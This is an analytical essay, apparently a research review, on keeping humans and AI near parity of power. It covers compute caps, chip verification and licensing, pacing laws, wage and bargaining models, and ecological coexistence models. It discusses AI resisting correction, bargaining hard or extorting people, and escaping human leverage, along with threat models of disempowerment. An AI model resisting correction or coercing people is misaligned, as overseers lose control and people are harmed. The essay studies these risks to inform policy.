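The table shows how long other caps would last. Aguirre cites the 2.5-fold rate for image recognition, and tenfold is the highest estimate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier. The slowest rate only illustrates what strict limits on research might achieve.

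| How far the cap is below what the AI needs today | Needs fall 1.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 18 years | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 26 years | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, making a cap on computing power ten times stricter delays that capability by only about two more years. Slowing algorithmic progress would delay it much longer. Regulators could instead cut the cap to a third of its level every year, but they would have to police smaller and smaller computers. A rule that at first covered any group of more than 16 advanced chips would have to cover single chips after two and a half years. Falling hardware prices add to the problem. If the price of a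 given level of performance also fell by 30 percent a year, the equipment needed for a capability would drop in cost from $500,000 to about $1,500 in four years.

Progress isn't steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. One such discovery would immediately shorten a cap's useful life by 1.8 years.

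Two things could slow the erosion. First, some algorithms seem to work better in larger training runs, so a cap might hold back the research that would undermine it. Second, human-level AI may require some minimum amount of computation. By the estimate mentioned earlier, a human's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ operations. If no algorithm could learn more efficiently than a brain, a cap well below that number would permanently prevent human-level AI. But nobody has shown that the brain is the limit, and such a cap would also forbid many models that people already use.

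### International limits on training

Aguirre would bar AI systems that are autonomous, general and at least as capable as the best humans. AI with only one or two of these properties would be legal, such as a self-driving car or a very knowledgeable adviser that never acts on its own. Aguirre would discourage systems with all three mainly by making developers liable for any harm those systems did, whether or not the developers were at fault, and later through licensing.

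Hard limits on computing power would back this up. No AI's output could draw on more than $10^{27}$ FLOP in total, and no AI could run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These caps are far above the human level. If AI learned as efficiently as a brain, $10^{27}$ FLOP would be enough for a thousand human lifetimes of learning. The caps could prevent a runaway to superintelligence for a time, but keeping AI near human level would depend mostly on the liability rules. Aguirre accepts that better hardware and algorithms would erode the caps, and says that at the rate of improvement seen in image recognition, the caps wouldn't be useful for very long.

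Verification would rely on the chip industry, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Each chip could sign its messages with a secret key stored on it. Inspectors could time the replies to work out where a chip was, since no signal travels faster than light. A chip could also require a licence for every batch of work, so that a regulator could switch off an AI by refusing to renew the licence.

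Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Some models released in 2025 already exceeded the higher limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

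A fixed cap would become less effective as algorithms improved, so the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to verify, because an idea can spread in a conversation without leaving the purchase records and power bills that computers do. Scher's group thinks the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

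How much a developer gains by continuing depends on who else has stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If everyone else stood still at parity, a defector whose AI improved fivefold a year would be twice as capable as the rest after about five months, or in less than three months at 25-fold a year. The other countries would have to discover the violation and stop it within that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violation would be quick if the world's chips were left in place. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could delay a violator by a decade or more, but it would cost far more and be less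 likely to win political support.

The agreement also depends on stopping early. Once an AI can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, because existing models could find algorithms that get around the cap. Scher's group thought in 2025 that its plan would work if countries adopted it then. METR found that AI is probably the main reason progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, so it may already be too late for a version that controls only training.

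### Speed limits and bans in the United States

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up, while predicting that progress would "still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and sets out principles for a law. Under one of them, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Safety research would be exempt, and a government agency could extend the wait (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

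A required wait before each generation of models can help build the next would cap how fast the feedback loop runs, but not how capable AI eventually becomes. Suppose each generation doubles capability and needs the previous generation's help. Going from half the human level to twice the human level takes two generations, so the waits alone would make this take at least four to six months. Even if developers did everything else instantly, a 90-day wait would keep growth below about 17-fold a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would allow growth of many millionfold a year, so other constraints would matter far more.

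The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue research during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a 60- to 90-day wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines only six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, over which the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

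An agency that extended the wait whenever AI pulled ahead would tighten the limit as the gap grew. But the agency could only slow AI down. If AI research effort reached twice the human level and then stopped growing, human research effort would still take about 18 years to catch up at its current growth rate of 4 percent a year.

Amodei would rely partly on outside evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun doing this, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies aren't giving evaluators all the access they promised because they want to protect trade secrets. The voluntary version is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research, and therefore what its 14-day rule forbids.

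Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so secretly skipping one or two 90-day waits could decide who leads. Falling training costs wouldn't shorten the wait, but they would let smaller companies that the law doesn't cover do what only the leaders can do now. Amodei also wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to compute caps. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Capability thresholds don't become weaker as algorithms improve, but someone has to judge when a model has crossed one, and Amodei gives no figures for them.

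The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would also limit capability directly. In an early summary, the ban covered AI that could "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, which would have outlawed individual parity. The definition Common Dreams quotes from the later version covers AI that exceeds humans across most domains or could disempower humanity. Taken alone, that definition would allow AI to match humans but not exceed them.

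But the bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research. If so, the bill would hold AI below the human level.

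Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence verify compliance. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve their companies. As training gets cheaper, the limit would stay the same because the bill defines it by what AI can do, but more people could afford to break it each year. The department couldn't reach developers abroad, so the bill relies on export controls and on agreements that the United States would still have to negotiate.

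The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to MeriTalk. Unusually, the bill could therefore lower the ratio of AI to human capability after AI had pulled ahead, whereas a waiting period or a cap on new training could only slow its rise. Parity would still depend on continued enforcement, since the department would have to find each system and prevail every time against whoever was running it, and perhaps against the system itself.

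The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Casar has suggested a narrower ban on AI that improves AI, which might attract some Republicans. This ban would weaken the feedback loop, but developers could still end aggregate parity by running more copies of the AIs they already had.

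## Whether mutual need protects humans once capabilities diverge

AI could surpass humans in capability and still need them. If chip factories, power stations and courts still depended on human work, an AI that overruled people would lose much of its own output, and people who shut AI down would lose much of theirs. Humans and AI could then remain roughly equal in power even after AI became more capable. But AI might get what it needs from people while leaving them poorer than they were before it existed.

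### Why a worse worker still gets hired

The best-known argument that people will stay needed is based on comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, even if someone else is better at all of them. Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything.

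In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power lets an AI provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. The same computing power would produce $2,000 an hour if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Suppose the doctor could produce only $20 an hour as an engineer.

| Arrangement for one hour | Medicine | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
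| AI does engineering, human doesn't work | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| AI does engineering, human does medicine | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| AI does medicine, human does engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |

The AI is five times better than the human at medicine but 100 times better at engineering, so its time is better spent on engineering. Hiring the human doctor adds $200.

Smith thinks this holds however cheap AI becomes, because a richer society would want more of whatever AI does best, and so there would always be better uses for computing power than the least valuable jobs. But the argument only works if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of computing power does this, because human brains don't run on chips, but a shortage of energy or land would limit people too. Reintroducing the essay in 2026, Smith stresses that good jobs are possible rather than certain,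 and asks for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

### When the gains from trade aren't enough to live on

Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain can be too small to live on. Suppose a doctor earns $200 an hour, and their food, housing and heating take land and energy that cost $50 for each hour worked. If AI could use the same land and energy to produce $300 of output, its owners would bid the price up towards $300, and the doctor couldn't pay it. While the doctor is alive, employing them is still better than leaving them idle, but the economy would produce more if AI had their land and energy.

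Smith accepts this exception and gives a milder present-day example, in which farms use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years for reasons that have little to do with energy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also expect chips to be scarce at first, but point out that people can build more chip factories, while they can't make more land or minerals.

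Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how a fixed resource lowers wages. Let output be

$$Y = Z L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1,$$

where $Z$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour including AI workers, $K$ is capital and $W$ is land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor $m$ while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of $m^{-c}$. With land's share $c$ at 10 percent, a thousandfold increase in workers and machines halves wages, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. At 30 percent, wages fall to about an eighth.

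Technology might well keep wages up for a long time, and Barnett expects it to do so for many years after AI can do all work. But productivity can't grow forever. At 1 percent a year, it would rise by a factor of about $10^{129}$ in 30,000 years. In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, because the workforce would shrink until wages recovered. AI workers could lower this floor to the cost of running a machine, as Shulman and Bostrom also argue. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

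Wages could fall for reasons besides land and energy. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and let machines take over harder tasks each year. In the scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. With the paper's parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. The final wage is what a worker would produce without machines. Workers had earned more because the machines' output depended on people doing the remaining tasks, and that advantage disappears.

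If some tasks always stay too hard for machines, wages in this model can keep rising, provided that investment keeps up with automation. A resource in fixed supply prevents this. When Korinek and Suh add one that accounts for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though machines never learn to do every task.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result about wages. Once AI can do every task, nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. But total wages can't fall below what people would have earned in a world without AI, because a group of workers could set up a zone without it. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result, because Restrepo's workers start without computers and so can't lose the advantage of working alongside them. Restrepo acknowledges that this minimum isn't guaranteed if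 the zone has to compete with AI for land and energy.

Even if wages hold up, labour becomes a tiny part of the economy. Let $R$ be the ratio of the work AI can do to the work humans can do. When AI does every kind of work, labour's share of income in Restrepo's model is

$$\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

People do half of all work at aggregate parity, 9 percent when AI does ten times as much as they do, and 1 percent when it does about a hundred times as much. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, their share falls from half to 1 percent in five years. A general strike would then reduce economic output by about 1 percent, so people would have very little leverage from their work.

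People could still live well if they owned part of the growing economy. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they also have income from investments and other sources. The three have an interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Still, the conclusion follows if ownership is widespread and secure. At a return of 5 percent, someone who spends $30,000 a year needs $600,000 in investments. Many people own far less, and those who own enough would depend on powerful AIs, or the people who control them, to keep respecting their property.

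### What an indifferent AI would pay

Mohseni models the relationship as a bargain over one unit of resources, of which humans get a share $x$ and AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ measures how much people can do with the resources they have. Before AI, humans have everything and $s = 1$, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI raises $s$, so people need a smaller share to live as well as they did. That share, $x_h$, equals $1/s$. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them.

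The AI has a goal of its own, and $\kappa$ measures how much of it the AI can achieve with all the resources. It works at full productivity only if humans get at least $\bar{x}$, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction $\theta$, its independence. Finally, the AI's payoff is

$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\, u_H(x),$$

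where $G(x)$ is what it achieves towards its goal and $\alpha$ is its alignment. An AI with $\alpha = 0$ doesn't care about people at all and gives them resources only in payment for what they supply.

Such an AI could keep everything, do without humans and achieve $\theta\kappa$. If it gives humans a share of at least $\bar{x}$, it achieves $\kappa(1-x)$. It gains from the deal only if

$$\kappa(1-x) > \theta\kappa, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1-\theta.$$

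Humans end up better off than before AI only if $x$ is more than $x_h$. A deal that benefits both therefore exists only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Capability has cancelled out, because a more capable AI achieves more with human help and more without it, in the same proportion.

If $s = 10$ and $\bar{x} = 0.05$, then $x_h = 0.1$, and trade can benefit both sides until the AI's independence reaches 0.9.

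| AI's independence | Largest human share the AI would accept | Human payoff at that share, relative to before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 157 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 137 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 100 percent |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 80 percent |

Reducing the resources needed to satisfy people helps only a little. If $s$ rose to 100, they would need a hundredth of the resources, but the limit would rise only to 0.95, because the AI would still have to give them 0.05 to get their help.

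### Why people can lose while AI still needs them

The last column of the table shows the most that people could get. An AI that bargained hard would leave them with much less. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what that side gets if there is no agreement. For humans this can be worse than life before AI, because in a conflict they could lose things they already had.

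Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power and a breakdown would cost people half their pre-AI payoff. The AI then offers the smallest share that keeps people working, 0.05. They accept because this gives them 62 percent of their pre-AI payoff, while refusing would leave them with 50 percent. The result is the same even if the AI depends on them completely.

Mohseni also traces a path on which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining together, with $s = 3$. Deals that benefit both sides exist until independence reaches about two thirds, but humans fall below their pre-AI payoff when it reaches only about one third. In a sweep of more than 16,000 parameter combinations, such deals existed in 62 percent, but an AI that didn't care about people made one in only 37 percent. Mohseni warns that these percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen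 for each parameter.

Competition between AIs for human partners would help people by bidding up what they receive. But no AI would offer more than $1-\theta$, so competition can't make up for AIs no longer needing people.

Humans can also gain leverage from the damage they could do to the AI. Let $\gamma$ be the loss they could impose on it, as a fraction of everything it could achieve. Once the AI is fully independent of humans, it would leave them better off than before only if $\gamma$ is more than $x_h$, which is a tenth in this example. This leverage is the closest the model comes to power parity without mutual need, though the AI would prefer a world without humans.

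Mohseni assumes that $\gamma$ falls as AI becomes more capable. If the damage people could do stayed fixed while AI capability grew fivefold a year, a threat to half of the AI's output would become a threat to a tenth of it within a year. But the damage from some threats grows with AI capability. Cutting the power to every data centre would stop all the AIs in them, however capable they were. It is unclear whether people could still do this after AI had spread to more places and learned to defend itself.

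### How much an independent AI would have to care

If AI becomes fully independent and people can't threaten it, it has to care about them for the relationship to leave them better off. Giving people $x_h$ costs the AI $\kappa x_h$ of its own goal and gives people their pre-AI payoff, $b_H \approx 0.63$. The AI's alignment therefore has to be at least

$$\alpha^* \geq \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

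This minimum holds however the two sides bargain. Mohseni also gives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power. The results for $s = 10$ are as follows.

| AI capability ($\kappa$) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

An alignment of 0.94 means that the AI gives human welfare 94 percent of the weight in its decisions and its own goal 6 percent. The exact figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, so a developer can't use them to work out how well aligned a real AI has to be. The important result is that each tenfold rise in $\kappa$ requires the AI to care ten times as much about people, relative to its own goal. That care would also have to survive competition from less aligned AIs that keep more for themselves.

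At the same time, satisfying people could come to take fewer resources. If $s$ rose in step with $\kappa$, the minimum would stay at 0.61 for all three levels of capability. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only up to a point.

### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the supply

The earlier example assumed that humanity bargains as one party, which it rarely does in practice. Suppose the AI needs something that several identical groups of people could supply. Each group would rather accept less than get nothing, so they underbid each other until the supplier gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. In the earlier example, that is half of what people had before AI. Mohseni concludes that the AI's dependence on people protects them only if they control a chokepoint, something the AI can't get elsewhere. All the suppliers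 could create one by bargaining together, as a union does, but each would gain by undercutting the rest.

Companies that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, control a chokepoint, while most office workers don't because AI could hire someone else. In an example with $\kappa = 100$, Mohseni gives control of computing to an elite of 5 percent of the population. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to be better off too, even when independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that ordinary people bargain less well and lose more in a conflict. With the elite's advantages, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

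A similar bargain applies while AI remains a tool, but people are then bargaining with the AI's owners, and $\alpha$ measures how much those owners care about everyone else. Chip controls might preserve human leverage over AI for years and still do little for most people.

### Whether a more capable AI needs people less

Mohseni's assumption that independence rises with capability could be wrong. An AI could surpass every human scientist and still rely on people to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. People might also keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do, just as they found new work after earlier waves of automation.

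Korinek and Suh are sceptical of this hope. New jobs combine small mental operations that people could already perform. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all these operations could also do the new jobs. If some operations need far more computation than others, though, people might keep doing those for a long time.

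People's leverage depends heavily on whether AI still needs them for any essential task. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, AI without people would keep a fraction $R/(1+R)$ of total output, which corresponds roughly to Mohseni's $\theta$. This fraction passes 0.9 once AI does more than nine times as much work as people. At fivefold annual growth, that happens 16 months after aggregate parity. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, output without people is zero as long as only they can do one kind of task, even if it makes up 1 percent of all work. People would keep almost all their leverage until machines could do the last of these tasks, and then lose it suddenly.

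Reality would probably be less abrupt, because if people withdrew, AI could do the missing work badly, use up its stocks or redesign its factories. Still, the comparison suggests that human leverage could outlast cognitive parity by years or decades, depending on how long it takes to automate the physical supply chain for chips and power. It also suggests that people may lose this leverage without a slow decline in their usefulness to warn them. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as what AI can do.

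Governments could try to keep AI dependent on people by requiring human workers at crucial points, such as power stations. Korinek and Suh consider a related policy of reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But this works because people choose to have humans in those roles. An AI that didn't share this preference would lose nothing if the judges stopped work, unless the law also gave them power over something the AI needed. Rules requiring human workers would also have to be enforced continually, since every company would save money by evading them.

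### Whether an AI would want what people have

The need for near-perfect alignment depends on the AI's goal being insatiable, meaning that a more capable AI always has more valuable uses for extra resources. Mohseni repeated the parameter sweep with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. Where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median alignment needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and near-perfect alignment was never necessary.

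In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) says a very powerful AI wouldn't leave humans alone just because, as people often argue, it could easily spare the resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only about 0.000000045 percent of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault wouldn't send just because he can afford it.

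Each side is right for some goals the AI might have. In Mohseni's formula, $\kappa x_h$ is what the AI could achieve with the resources people need. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the Earth's sunlight is worth just as many paperclips however much sunlight it has from elsewhere, so having more resources doesn't make it more willing to spare the Earth. If extra resources matter less the more it has, what it gives up by sparing the Earth becomes negligible as its resources grow. If the value of those resources rises with their logarithm, on a scale comparable to human welfare, an alignment of less than one part in a billion would be enough for it to spare the Earth. The AI would still need to care about people a little, because an AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

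The model's most alarming numbers assume that AIs will have insatiable goals, which is its least certain assumption. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, so the possibility should be taken seriously. But nobody knows which kind of goal future AIs will have. An AI could also have a task that it can finish, or several goals that each bring diminishing returns.

Barnett raises another objection in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024). As people become less important to the economy, AIs would find it easier to harm them but would also have less reason to. Barnett's example is hunter-gatherers, who don't run the world's governments and rarely get in anyone's way, so few people have any reason to attack them. Barnett also argues that AIs would treat people better than humans treat wild animals, because people can negotiate and make agreements, and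 might enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers. AIs might also protect less capable minds because they could expect more capable AIs to overtake them.

This is a good reply to the idea that AIs would go out of their way to attack people once they no longer needed them. It is weaker if AIs want what people have. Farmers and states took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used, usually because the land was valuable and not because its inhabitants were a threat. Barnett's own argument about wages includes a peaceful version of this, in which AIs push up the price of land until people can't earn enough to eat.

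In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes argues that people would have less and less to offer AIs, and that a war against people would become less risky. AIs could then demand more for keeping the peace, until the best deal on offer was a painless death. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much wealth that even extortion would leave people better off than if AIs had never existed. Mohseni's model shows how this could fail, because people's share of the wealth depends on what happens if they refuse a deal. Byrnes and Barnett also disagree about Barnett's norm of protecting the weak. Byrnes thinks human norms hold because nearly everyone wants to fit in, and that AIs without that motive would follow them only as long as someone could enforce them.

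Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they lose nothing when bargaining fails and can live as they did before. Some people would still object if they also valued being able to correct the AI. Let $c$ be the weight they give to this control, $\rho$ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and $\bar{g}$ how far the AI has achieved its goal, from 0 to 1. When the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs an alignment of at least

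$$\frac{\rho\bar{g}}{\rho\bar{g}+c}.$$

If people care equally about control and consumption, correct the AI half the time, and face an AI that has fully achieved its goal, the minimum alignment needed for safety is 0.5. This minimum doesn't rise with capability, so an AI with modest goals could be safe without being close to perfectly aligned. But it rises with $\rho$, how often people correct the AI, because an AI that expects more correction has more reason to resist.

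### Mitochondria, livestock and horses

Mutual need may protect a weaker partner only while the need lasts. Mitochondria have survived inside their host cells because those cells rely on them for energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the one essential job its mitochondrion still performed, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether. Mohseni takes this as a warning about relationships that depend on usefulness alone. Unlike the mitochondrion, though, people might be able to respond by finding another role or another host.

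Domesticated animals have done extremely well in numbers. Chickens, for example, outnumber people. But farmers decide when chickens breed, what they eat and when they die, so a large population is little evidence that its members live well. Many dogs no longer work but live better than chickens because their owners are fond of them. In Mohseni's terms, these dogs depend on care rather than exchange. People in a similar position could be comfortable, but they wouldn't have power parity with their keepers.

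Working horses are the closest economic parallel. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after engines became better at it, yet the United States lost most of its horses and mules as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Smith explains that although feed had become cheaper, horses also needed city land for stables and people's time for care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses, mainly for entertainment, but far fewer.

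Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own almost everything that AI runs on. They can also vote, sue and organise, and Smith expects governments to step in long before AI's demand for energy causes people to starve. These are real advantages, but most of them come from institutions rather than from people being useful. Property rights, for example, would protect people only as long as whoever controls the AI respects them.

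## What population models say about lasting coexistence

Ecologists use mathematical models to work out when two competing populations can coexist, and researchers have begun to build similar models of humans and AIs. In these models, coexistence requires only that both populations survive. A few people living beside a vast AI population would count, so rough parity is a much stricter requirement.

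### Two populations with shared resources

The simplest model is the Lotka–Volterra competition model, a pair of equations that *Coexistence and duality in competing species models* (2018) gives in general form. Let $H$ be the number of humans and $A$ the number of AIs:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + \alpha_H A}{K_H}\right), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = r_A A\left(1 - \frac{A + \alpha_A H}{K_A}\right).$$

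The human carrying capacity, $K_H$, is the number of people the available resources could support if there were no AIs. $K_A$ is the number of AIs they could support if there were no people. The human and AI populations grow at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$ while they are small, and more slowly as resources run short. $\alpha_H$ is the effect of one AI on human growth relative to the effect of one more human. If it is 0.5, two AIs use up as much of what people need as one more person would. $\alpha_A$ is the effect of one human on AI growth relative to the effect of one more AI.

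Both populations last if each can recover after becoming rare. Suppose only a few people are left and AIs have reached their carrying capacity. The number of people then grows at the rate $r_H(1-\alpha_H K_A/K_H)$, which is positive only if $\alpha_H K_A < K_H$. The same reasoning for a few AIs among many people gives $\alpha_A K_H < K_A$. These conditions are equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{K_A} > \frac{\alpha_H}{K_H} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{K_H} > \frac{\alpha_A}{K_A}.$$

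An extra AI slows AI growth in proportion to $1/K_A$ and human growth in proportion to $\alpha_H/K_H$, so the left-hand inequality means that AIs limit themselves more than they limit people. The right-hand one means that people limit themselves more than they limit AIs. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* puts the rule in biological terms: coexistence is possible when competition within each species is stronger than competition between them. The populations then settle at

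$$H^* = \frac{K_H - \alpha_H K_A}{1-\alpha_H\alpha_A}, \qquad A^* = \frac{K_A - \alpha_A K_H}{1-\alpha_H\alpha_A},$$

and return to these numbers after a disturbance.

If humans and AIs needed exactly the same things in the same amounts, both $\alpha$s would be 1, and lasting coexistence would require $K_A$ to be both larger and smaller than $K_H$. That is impossible, so one population would die out. Ecologists call this Gause's principle, and *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) introduces it with the example of red and grey squirrels.

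The growth rates don't appear in the conditions for coexistence, so how fast AIs can be copied affects how soon the populations reach their final state, but not whether that state includes people. That depends on the carrying capacities, and AI's carrying capacity, $K_A$, rises with better hardware and algorithms. The table shows what happens as $K_A$ rises with both $\alpha$ values fixed at 0.5.

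| AI carrying capacity, relative to human | Human population, as a share of its carrying capacity | AIs per human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 percent | 1 |
| 1.25 | 50 percent | 2 |
| 1.5 | 33 percent | 4 |
| 1.9 | 7 percent | 28 |
| 2 or more | 0 | No humans |

This model pulls the populations back towards a stable ratio, but the carrying capacities determine that ratio. If the two capacities start equal, a rise of only 25 percent in AI's gives AIs a two-to-one majority. If $K_A$ grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of computing power, it would go from equalling the human carrying capacity to doubling it in about nine months. People wouldn't vanish on that date, since human populations change over generations, but the model would no longer have a stable human population above zero.

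Less overlap between the resources that people and AI use would only delay the point at which people are squeezed out. With $\alpha_H$ at 0.01, AI's carrying capacity could rise to 100 times the human one before that happened, which would take five years at the same growth rate. For people to be safe indefinitely, $\alpha_H$ has to fall as fast as $K_A$ rises. This means nearly all of AI's extra capacity has to come from resources that people don't use, such as sunlight in space.

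Competing species sometimes evolve to use different resources, which biologists call character displacement. But a species benefits from switching resources only if the competition harms it, and competition from a small human population would barely affect a large AI one. A law that reserved land and energy for people would have the same effect as less overlap in resource use, for as long as somebody enforced it.

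### When it pays an AI to help people

In the Lotka–Volterra model each population can only harm the other, whereas people build AIs, repair them and pay for their work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT completed in November 2026, allows each population to help the other. AIs in the paper's model belong to lineages, families of copies that share weights and infrastructure. A single failure, such as a power shortage or a flaw in the weights, can therefore hit a whole lineage, and the copies then need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore AIs that have helped them, helping people makes a lineage more likely to recover.

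In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either does something useful for people or puts all its resources into making more copies. Helping costs a fraction $c$ of those resources. A shared failure happens in a given cycle with probability $p$. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they direct their help. Finally, $h$ is the lineage's own capacity to recover, divided by the capacity that people supply. Over many cycles, the lineage that grows fastest is the one whose copies help people a fraction

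$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\,(1-s+h)$$

of the time. If the formula gives a negative number, the best fraction is zero, and if it gives more than one, the best fraction is one.

The term $p/c$ is the value of helping people as insurance against failures. Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of cycles and helping uses 10 percent of resources. If people never make mistakes and AIs can't recover alone, the best lineage helps people 20 percent of the time. A lineage that never helped would grow faster in normal cycles, but the first failure would wipe it out.

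The rest of the formula accounts for people restoring AIs that didn't help and AIs restoring themselves, both of which make insurance less worthwhile. With these numbers, helpfulness disappears if people's accuracy is below about 86 percent, even when AIs depend on them completely. It also disappears once AIs have about a fifth of people's capacity to restore them, however accurate people are. Lo and Zhao conclude that dependence isn't enough to sustain helpfulness. An AI lineage that makes humanity richer or more numerous gains no advantage from doing so if its competitors benefit equally.

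People could also reward helpful AIs in normal times. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of what a copy would otherwise have for making more copies, selection favours AIs that always help when

$$(2s-1)B \geq c.$$

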